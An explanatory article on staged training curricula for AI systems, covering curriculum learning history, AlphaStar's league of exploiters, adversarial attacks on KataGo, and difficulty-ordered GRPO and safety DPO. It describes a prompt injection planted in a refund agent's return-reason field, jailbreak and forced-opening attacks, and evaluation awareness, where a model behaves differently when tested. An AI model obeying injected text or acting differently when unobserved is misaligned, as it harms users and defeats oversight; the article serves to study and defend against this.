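# Staged training for AI systems: constrained tasks, adversaries, peers and real users

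## What a staged curriculum is

A curriculum, in machine learning, is a planned order or mix of training tasks that changes as the learner improves. The oldest kind sorts examples from easy to hard. A staged curriculum also changes where the difficulty comes from. The AI system first practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, then faces opponents and other AI systems that probe its weaknesses, and then meets real people, first a few and then many. A stage is a period of training, testing or release with its own source of difficulty and its own limits on what the system can affect. A gate is the evidence a developer requires before the system moves to the next stage.

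No published system seems to have gone through this whole sequence as a single tested method. The sequence organises practices that different groups developed separately and for different reasons. Each case examined here, from the game-playing agent AlphaStar in 2019 to the language models of 2026, covers part of it.

### Early history: 1993 to 2009

The idea goes back at least to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), which tested whether a small neural network could learn grammar. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which training changes slightly after each error.) The network read sentences from an invented miniature English, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", one word at a time, and predicted the next word. To predict a plural verb like "see", it had to keep track of the plural "boys" through the clause in between.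 When Elman trained it on the full language from the start, it failed, even on the sentences it had trained on.

Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, the second had 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and the share of complex sentences kept rising until the fifth phase had nothing else. This time the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences. A second experiment used the full language throughout but wiped the network's memory after every third or fourth word at first, then less often with each phase. That worked about as well, although the first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five. He was mainly interested in children, whose memory grows while they learn to talk.

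Elman himself noted that some problems require a network to "start big", because it settles on a wrong rule if it sees only part of the data. A later reply, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, reported that networks like Elman's could learn language-like grammars without simplified input, and that holding back complex sentences often hindered learning.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the approach in machine learning and formally defined it in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Let P(z) be the mix of examples that the system must finally handle. At step λ, which runs from 0 to 1, training draws on a reweighted mix Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z)·P(z), where each weight W lies between 0 and 1. The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the mix (its entropy) keeps rising, and every weight ends at 1. Such a curriculum starts with a narrow set of examples and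 adds more without removing any. The staged curricula of the 2020s are looser, since they also change who or what sets the task.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that saw both sets mixed together from the start did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain. In a language experiment, the vocabulary grew from 5,000 to 20,000 words in steps of 5,000. This curriculum gave a real but small benefit, reducing the average log rank of the correct word from 2.83 to 2.78 (lower is better). Bengio and colleagues set the pace by hand, but they suggested that a learner might instead concentrate on examples "neither too easy nor too hard" for its current ability. Many later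 methods try to automate that choice.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the later cases concern language models, which go through several kinds of training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but no habit of doing what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate good responses to example prompts.

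In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two responses. The developer can train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, trains on the chosen and rejected responses themselves. Reinforcement learning is the more general method, in which the model makes attempts, each earns a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a reward model or from a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

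Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, took these steps in roughly that order. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists three phases of base training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Even this sequence had a trace of a curriculum. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers removed reinforcement-learning prompts on which the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, was already too high for it to learn anything. The order of the steps is a convention, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes another open model, Apertus 1.5, which had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no imitation step.

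Developers also call these steps stages, but the steps differ in the kind of feedback the model gets. The stages of a staged curriculum differ instead in where the challenge comes from and what is at risk, and most happen during or after reinforcement learning.

### Five stages and a refund agent

| Stage | Source of challenge | Success | Harm from a failure | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
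| Constrained tasks | Tasks with checkable answers | A program confirms the result | None outside the simulation | High pass rate on tasks absent from training |
| Adversaries | People or models that search for failures | The system does its proper job despite the attack | Simulated losses, provided the isolation holds | Few successful attacks by unfamiliar attackers, and few refusals of honest requests |
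| Peers | AI systems that challenge, criticise or correct | Answers improve, and right answers survive bad criticism | Shared errors that enter the training data | Gains that an independent check confirms |
| Limited group of real users | Real requests, in small numbers | Users get what they need and staff rarely step in | Real losses, up to a cap | Enough conversations with few incidents, and a working way to roll back |
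| Wider release | Everybody, including people with a reason to cheat | Performance holds as use changes | Losses that repeat before anyone notices | Continued monitoring, which decides whether the system stays in service |

In an invented example, a shop wants an AI agent that can answer customers, look up their orders and issue refunds. The shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery and, after that, only for faulty goods.

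The agent starts on a copy of the order database with play money. Early tasks involve a single item returned on time. Harder ones add discount codes, half-returned bundles and requests on day 31, when the agent should refuse a refund. A program compares each refund with the correct figure. The developer also keeps a held-out test, which uses tasks, attacks or opponents kept out of training. An agent that has merely memorised the practice orders will fail it. Even a good score leaves a large gap in the testing, because every simulated customer so far has told the truth.

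So the shop brings in a red team, a group of people or models that search for a system's failures so that the developer can fix them. One tester poses as an angry regional manager. Another types an order into the "reason for return" box, telling the agent to refund everything on the account. The second attack is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. Training the agent on such attacks and rewarding it for resisting them is called adversarial training. Examples of attacks can come from human red-teamers, language models instructed to attack, or real attacks on released systems, as *GPT-Red* (2026) explains. They can also come from self-play, in which a model trains against itself, its earlier versions or other models training alongside it.

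The developer has to measure both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that cause the failure in question, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, such as turning away an honest customer on day 12. The attack success rate is misleading on its own because an agent that never refunds anyone gets a perfect score of zero.

A peer agent is another AI system that challenges, criticises or corrects the learner during training. In the shop example, a second model reads each draft decision and might point out that the 30 days run from delivery, not from the order date. The agent corrects the refund, and the correction becomes training material. However, both models could misread the policy in the same way and agree on the wrong amount. Peers don't have to come after adversaries, and a developer could sensibly use both at once or reverse the order.

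Real customers come next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a "shadow mode", in which the agent works on real requests but cannot act on anything. The shop's staff make the actual decisions, and the developer compares the agent's decisions with theirs. After that, the agent might serve a few hundred customers and issue refunds of up to £20 without approval. Customers will now raise cases that no task writer had thought of, such as asking about two orders in one message or returning a gift that someone else bought.

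After wider release, a trick that cost the shop £20 in the trial can appear on a forum in the morning and cost thousands by the evening. This is one reason to keep some protections outside the model, such as a daily limit in the payment system, which still holds when the trick works on the agent. Developers have been moving in this direction. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The developer also adds new failures to the simulated tasks and replays them after every change, so in practice training keeps returning to earlier stages.

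In a survey, Qi and colleagues recommend adding explicit gates to a similar pipeline. On replayed incidents, the agent must show no regressions in the most important scenarios. In simulation and red teaming, the rate of catastrophic events must stay under a limit, for example 0.1%. In shadow mode or limited live use, anomalies must be rare, and any violation triggers an automatic rollback. They do not test whether gates at these levels would have stopped a bad release.

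### Learning efficiently, behaving robustly, justifying release

A developer may stage training to help a system learn more from the same effort, to make its behaviour hold up when someone tries to break it, or to gather evidence on whether to release it. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same material can serve all of them. For example, a batch of fake refund requests can teach an agent, harden it against attacks or test it. But once the agent has trained on those requests, the developer can no longer use them as a held-out test.

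The evidence for even the first purpose is weaker than the comparison with human schooling suggests. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard ordering with random ordering on synthetic reasoning tasks, under a fixed training budget, and found no consistent advantage in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls the results for pretraining mixed. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned a small model on three kinds of task and found that the best order was different for each. Easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku (20.5% accuracy, against 16.4% for random order), random order did best on code (60.7% against 58.0%), and a blend of the two did best on school-style mathematics. They explain that training on hard Sudoku puzzles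 keeps improving performance on easy ones, whereas in code and mathematics this effect is much weaker and the model needs to revisit earlier material.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a curriculum that makes an agent more capable also helps it resist attack. Hashmi and colleagues trained a small web agent first on a task curriculum and then against a prompt-injection attacker. The curriculum favoured form-filling tasks that the agent solved about half of the time. The curriculum alone raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 48.07% to 54.34%, presumably because a better agent finishes more tasks whatever the page contains. When they skipped the curriculum, the final agent's completion rate was 4.67 percentage points lower on clean tasks than with both stages, but only 0.44 points lower under attack. The two runs did not use equal computing power,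 so this compares whole pipelines rather than isolating the curriculum's effect, but it gives little reason to expect that good practice tasks will also make an agent robust to attack.

Robustness against familiar attackers also transfers only partly to new ones. The finished agent completed 57.48% of tasks under the attackers used to train it. Under Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in training, it completed 30.72%. This was better than the untrained agent's 23.00%, so some of the training carried over, but the agent still failed more than two thirds of the tasks. All of the attacks took place in a simulated web, with another model as judge and no real money at stake, so the results don't show how often real attackers would appear or how much each successful attack would cost.

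A clean trial with real users has the opposite weakness. If the refund agent handles 500 conversations without a wrongful refund, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, using the standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence (three divided by the number of trials). At 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean about 600 wrongful refunds. To support a limit of 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Those conversations would also have to resemble future ones, and they won't if the trial group included no determined cheats.

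Another problem with tests before release is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Some models can now do this, according to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A refund agent that detects the play money could pass every simulated gate and still treat real customers differently.

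## AlphaStar: human examples, a league of opponents, then human players

DeepMind built AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II. The agent first learned by imitating recorded human games. It then trained against hundreds of other agents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses, and finally played human players on the game's public server. AlphaStar went through more of the staged sequence than most research systems do, though the worst possible outcome was a lost game.

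In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units. In a game of about ten minutes, players take thousands of actions, choosing each from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities, and see only what is near their own units. Strategies also tend to form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no single best one to learn.

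### Imitating human replays

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They trained one neural network per race to predict the human player's next action. Each network also received a summary of that player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it learned many openings. Further training on 16,000 games won by much stronger players raised the win rate against the game's toughest built-in bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

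It would have been hard to get that far by trial and error alone. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, because using them well takes a long and precise series of actions. Reinforcement learning would therefore steer it away from aircraft before it learned their value.

For the same reason, Vinyals and colleagues kept using the human data after imitation ended. During reinforcement learning, they penalized each agent when its choices diverged from the imitator's, and sometimes gave it extra reward for following an opening from a human game. They measured the effect with ablations, which are experiments that remove or add one component at a time. They rated the agents by Elo, which is based on results against other players. On this scale, a bot that does nothing scored 0 and the toughest built-in bot scored 603. Without human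 data, the agent reached 149. The imitator scored 936, and an agent that started reinforcement learning from the imitator but made no further use of human data reached only 1,020. Adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the human openings raised it to 1,540.

### Why the latest version of oneself is a poor sparring partner

In the second stage, an agent earned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The simplest opponent is the agent's own latest version, which is always evenly matched with it. However, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent trained this way can forget how to beat its earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, winning more against its latest version each time but making no overall progress.

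An older remedy, fictitious self-play, picks opponents evenly from all past versions of the agent. This prevents cycles in theory but wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats almost every time. DeepMind weighted the selection instead and added agents with a different goal from the main ones. It called the whole group a league, which had three roles.

The main agents, one for each race, had to beat every opponent. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen copies of all past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.

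Main exploiters, also one per race, trained only to beat the main agents, so they could be useful even if they lost to everyone else. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the original imitator. The main agents then learned to beat the copy while the exploiter trained to find a new way to beat them. DeepMind compares a main exploiter to a friend who practises one strategy to expose a player's flaws.

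League exploiters, two per race, played against all the frozen players and looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They also added copies of themselves to the league, with a 25% chance of being reset each time.

These 12 learners trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips each. They produced almost 900 frozen players and played around 130 million games.

### The rule for choosing opponents

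Let x be the learner's estimated chance of beating a given opponent. The system gives that opponent a weight f(x), and the chance of selecting it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of f:

- f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours hard opponents. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones, and an opponent that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero.
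- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours even matches. The weight peaks at x = 0.5 and falls to zero for both certain wins and certain losses.

Suppose that there are three opponents, whom the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and that p = 2:

| Chance of winning, x | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | about 1% | 0.09 | about 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 23% | 0.25 | about 58% |
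| 0.1 | 0.81 | about 76% | 0.09 | about 21% |

The main agents normally used the hard rule. It matters most when one exploiter finds a rare winning trick. In a league of 900 players, choosing opponents evenly would give that exploiter about 0.1% of the games, so the learner could keep losing to it and still have an excellent average win rate. If the learner beats the exploiter 10% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, the hard rule gives the exploiter about 8% of the games, which shifts training toward the learner's worst matchup.

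The hard rule can also waste games, because a learner that loses every time gets little information about what to change. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used the even-match rule. This rule is similar to how Bengio and colleagues suggested choosing examples, except that the opponents keep changing.

### What the league added

The ablations used a smaller setup, with one map and only Protoss agents. The first set compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters:

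| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Weighted mix of past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half weighted mix | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing only against its latest version gave the agent nearly the best rating, but it forgot much more. Adding games against earlier versions kept the speed of self-play and avoided most of the forgetting, an advantage that the rating alone would barely have shown.

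Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. When each league played its best mix of agents against the others, the league without exploiters scored 6%, the one with main exploiters scored 35%, and the one with both kinds scored 62%. The test opponents included early league exploiters from the full training run, so the test may favour leagues that trained with exploiters.

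Evidence that the final main agents were hard to exploit is more mixed. The main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But the exploiters may also have had too little time to find the remaining weaknesses. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt the league with fewer resources, exploiters with shorter training could hardly catch up with the main agent. Better evidence of robustness is that AlphaStar's main agents also improved against 17 held-out agents, which followed specific human strategies such as an early rush.

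### Anonymous games against people

DeepMind tested three versions on Battle.net, the game's official online service: the imitator, the agent after 27 days in the league, and the final agent after 44 days. The service chose opponents and maps as it does for human players. Opponents had opted in to the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts. It saw the game through a limited camera view and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. A professional player approved these conditions. The three versions played 360 games in total.

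The imitator ranked in the top 16% of players and the 27-day agent in the top 0.5%. The final agent won 25 of 30 games as Protoss (rating 6,275), 18 of 30 as Terran (6,048) and 18 of 30 as Zerg (5,835). All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

Each version had stopped learning before these games, so they served only as a test. They show that skills from the league carried over to unfamiliar people, which was not guaranteed, because a league can settle on strategies that work only within it. They are much weaker evidence of how AlphaStar would perform against people who study it. DeepMind halted the 27-day agent's test after it lost its anonymity, then spread the final agent's games over several accounts to avoid identification. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did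 not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version, said of the final one that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo learned through self-play, without a league of exploiters. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

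Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It played early versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then blocked early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

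So they trained a second attacker against the patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

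The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell to around zero, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

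Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one of the others, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, which is the closest of the three to AlphaStar's exploiters. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot.

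| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, KataGo of May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by the last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by a newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
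| Vision transformer | Another ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

After nine rounds of defence, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers in the series, and with more search it almost stopped the newly trained attacker. But it had not learned the general idea of a ring under threat. Small changes to the ring's size or contents, which make little difference to a human player, were enough to beat it again. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. The web agent of Hashmi and colleagues similarly did better against familiar attackers than unfamiliar ones.

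The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions. Neither study attacked a league-trained agent, and both suggest that populations like AlphaStar's might be more robust. The limited evidence since then points to some improvement but no solution. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied league training to fighting games such as Street Fighter. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the same test, the league made agents harder for trained exploiters to beat, but people could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments. These agents had far less training than AlphaStar and no large collection of human games, so their results probably understate what a full league can do.

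*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* tries to improve the exploiters by giving each one a specific goal, and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. League training is still in use. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league that includes its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, and GPT-Red uses a population of language-model defenders.

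### From games to assistants

Vinyals and colleagues compare StarCraft to applications such as personal assistants and self-driving cars, which also must act on incomplete information and cope with unexpected behaviour. The comparison is reasonable, but league training relies on features of games that an assistant's work mostly lacks.

A game has a clear winner, and AlphaStar's reward, 70% threshold and opponent-weighting rule all depend on the game engine reporting who won. For the shop's refund agent, someone has to define a successful attack, and a program or another model has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, which it will sometimes get wrong. Tseng and colleagues point out that playing well and resisting attack don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because both mean winning. The two goals can conflict for the refund agent, which is why over-refusal is measured separately.

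AlphaStar trained on 130 million games, which would take two people about 2,500 years of nonstop play at ten minutes per game. A developer can simulate customers at that scale too, but the simulation may leave out whatever real customers do differently, whereas AlphaStar trained on the actual game of StarCraft. Attackers also have far more options against an assistant, since they can write anything, than in Go, where they can only place a stone or pass.

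Losing a game does no harm, so DeepMind could add agents trained only to beat the main agents, and then have the resulting system play strangers. The final AlphaStar failed to win 29 of its 90 games but still ranked in the top 0.2% of players, because a game ranking depends on average results. For the refund agent, a single trick that spreads among users can matter more than average performance.

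## Ordering tasks by difficulty: reinforcement learning and safety preferences

AlphaStar's opponents kept improving, so the league had to keep selecting which ones AlphaStar would face. In the constrained stage, the tasks stay the same, and the developer only chooses which ones the model practises on and when. Two experiments from 2026 test how much that choice matters, one by ordering school mathematics problems during reinforcement learning and the other by ordering pairs of safe and unsafe responses during preference training.

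### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The mathematics experiment uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to the same task, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates how each answer did compared with the rest of its group. This number is the answer's advantage:

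advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the refund agent attempts a task eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. With only one right answer, its advantage would be about +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the scores.

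If the model's pass rate on a task is p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8:

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the model solves 99% of the time wastes as many attempts as one it solves 1% of the time. AlphaStar's rule for choosing evenly matched opponents follows the same logic.

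### Fixed order, pass rates and replay

The simplest schedule is to measure the difficulty of every task once, before training, and then train from easy to hard. But the measurements go out of date as the model learns. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, while training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on that collection. The model's average pass rate on the tracked problems rose from 66% to 80%. At the start, 270 of them were of medium difficulty, meaning that the model solved them in 37.5% to 62.5% of 32 attempts. By the end, only 56 of those 270 were still in that range, and 104 others had moved into it.

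The ranking of the problems changed much less (the rank correlation between start and end was 0.81). A fixed order works as long as the ranking holds, but a developer who wants problems of medium difficulty needs to know the current pass rates.

Selection by pass rate therefore measures difficulty during training. The model attempts a problem eight times, and the problem qualifies only if the number of right answers falls within a chosen range. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true pass rate. If the range is three to five right answers, a problem with a true pass rate of 50% qualifies 71% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 75% still qualifies 32% of the time.

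In *CLPO*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) go further by having the model rewrite the problems. It simplifies those it usually fails, rephrases those it sometimes solves, and gets credit when a rewrite raises its pass rate. The open model Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3 across eight benchmarks with this method, compared with 62.0 with ordinary GRPO. This large gain comes from new practice material as well as better selection. The model could also get credit for a rewrite that gives away part of the solution, although its instructions ask it to preserve the reasoning.

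A third approach replays earlier material, because a model that has moved on to hard tasks may get worse at easy ones. In Ding and Ye's experiments, the blended schedule that did best on mathematics followed the easy-to-hard order but filled half of each stage with random examples from all levels. It scored 39.0%, compared with about 35% for both the pure easy-to-hard order and the random order.

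Ding and Ye then estimated how much replay each task needs. For each difficulty level, they calculated the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce its errors at that level. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for levels i and j, then

relative transfer = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A value of 1 means a training step on level j should help level i as much as a step on level i itself. Zero means the step has no effect on level i, and a negative value means it does harm. A schedule that replayed mainly the levels with low transfer beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 2.6 percentage points on Sudoku, 3.8 on mathematics and 1.2 on code.

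A task's pass rate does not measure how practising it affects other tasks or what the learner can learn next. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out that these effects are part of the value of practising the task. They had a language model estimate them for 256 goals in the game Craftax. These estimates helped a game-playing agent make substantial progress on some target goals where selection by recent progress had achieved little or nothing.

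### A step harder in mathematics

Li and colleagues used their measurements to test a staged schedule with five overlapping bands of difficulty. The model got five to seven of its eight answers right in the easiest band and one to three in the hardest.

They set aside 128 problems per band and tested the model on the current band's set every 50 updates. When the score had not improved by more than random noise for 100 updates, they went back to the best version of the model and moved it to the next band. This is a gate in miniature. They ran each schedule three times:

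| Schedule | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.41% |
| No selection by difficulty | 64.44% |
| Medium band throughout | 64.49% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22% |
| Staged, best version from the fourth band | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the fifth band | 64.05% |

Training without a curriculum gained three points, and staging added about one and a half more. Training only on medium-difficulty problems, which give the most mixed groups, was hardly better than no selection. So a problem that gives a strong training signal does not necessarily improve test performance.

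The staged schedule beat the fixed order by only 0.23, 0.38 and 1.44 points in the three runs. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so the smallest lead amounts to three questions. The comparison favours the other schedules in one respect, because Li and colleagues report those schedules' best test scores in hindsight but chose the staged version without looking at the test. However, only the staged schedule returned to its best version at each step, which might have helped the others too. The staged schedule also had fewer problems to train on. Li and colleagues therefore say that the results compare whole procedures.

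They conclude that difficulty can increase too far, because accuracy fell in the fifth band in all three runs. A lack of mixed groups can't be the reason, since the band excluded problems that the model always failed. But the model may instead have trained past its best point. In one run, its score on the fourth band's set fell from 64% to 56% within 50 updates while it was still practising on that band. A medium-only run lost 2.4 points on the main test between two checks, with no change in difficulty. Separating these explanations would require test scores for a model that stayed in the fourth band for the extra 100 updates. The study also covers only one small model and one set of problems.

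### Direct preference optimisation

A program can check a sum, but it can't easily check whether a response to a dangerous request is safe. Developers often use preference pairs instead, each with a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs by comparing the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. For each response, let

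gain = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the safe response − gain of the unsafe response))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training makes the safe response twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(…), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the gains grows. At a gap of 20 it is only 0.12, so further training on that pair changes the model little.

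### How Staged-Competence works

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, added a curriculum to DPO and called it Staged-Competence. They first measure how difficult each pair is for the particular model. The model answers the prompt, and a small text encoder converts its answer and the two prepared responses into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is

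m = similarity(own answer, safe response) − similarity(own answer, unsafe response)

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, then m = 0.5 and the pair is easy, because the model's answer is already similar to the safe response. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, the pair is hard. The measure is crude because similarly worded answers can differ in safety and because it uses only one answer per prompt. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a stronger encoder would produce a better order.

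They sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal groups, one for each stage. Within a stage, the model trains on random pairs from a pool that starts with the easiest and gradually widens. At step t of T, the pool contains this share of the group:

c = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²), with c₀ = 0.01

The pool reaches 50% of the group a quarter of the way through the stage, 71% halfway and 87% at three quarters, so it grows more slowly as the new pairs get harder. In the next stage, the model trains only on the next group. This would not be a curriculum under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires earlier examples to stay in the mix.

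Between stages, the newly trained model becomes the reference, which is meant to let each stage concentrate on its own pairs instead of relearning what came before. By the second stage, the model may already favour safe responses much more than the original did, even in pairs it has not seen. Judging from the loss, those pairs would then have little effect on it. A new reference sets the gap between the model and its reference back to zero and restores the pairs' full effect. However, the reference also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so replacing it lets the model drift further.

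### Fewer harmful responses

Kumar and colleagues first cleaned two popular datasets, in which the preferred response was often not the safe one. In one example, "Sure, what's your question?" was labelled as better than a refusal to give out a senator's home address. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was safe, and kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

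They then trained modified versions of three open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, that no longer had their built-in refusals. The main results compare Staged-Competence with standard DPO on the same cleaned data, and both reductions are absolute:

- On three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data, harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. This is 13.6 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms.
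- Across five kinds of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training), the average attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. This is 16.5 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms.

Before training, the models gave harmful responses to about 85% of the prompts, so standard DPO accounts for most of the improvement. Kumar and colleagues also tested partial versions of the curriculum. These are averages over the three models, and the last column is for an attack that forces the model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer:

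| Method | New reference at each stage | Harmful responses | Success of forced-opening attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | No | 23.5% | 45.3% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | No | 19.3% | 40.8% |
| Widening pool, one stage | No | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Three stages, random order within each | Yes | 19.1% | 34.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 9.9% | 22.6% |

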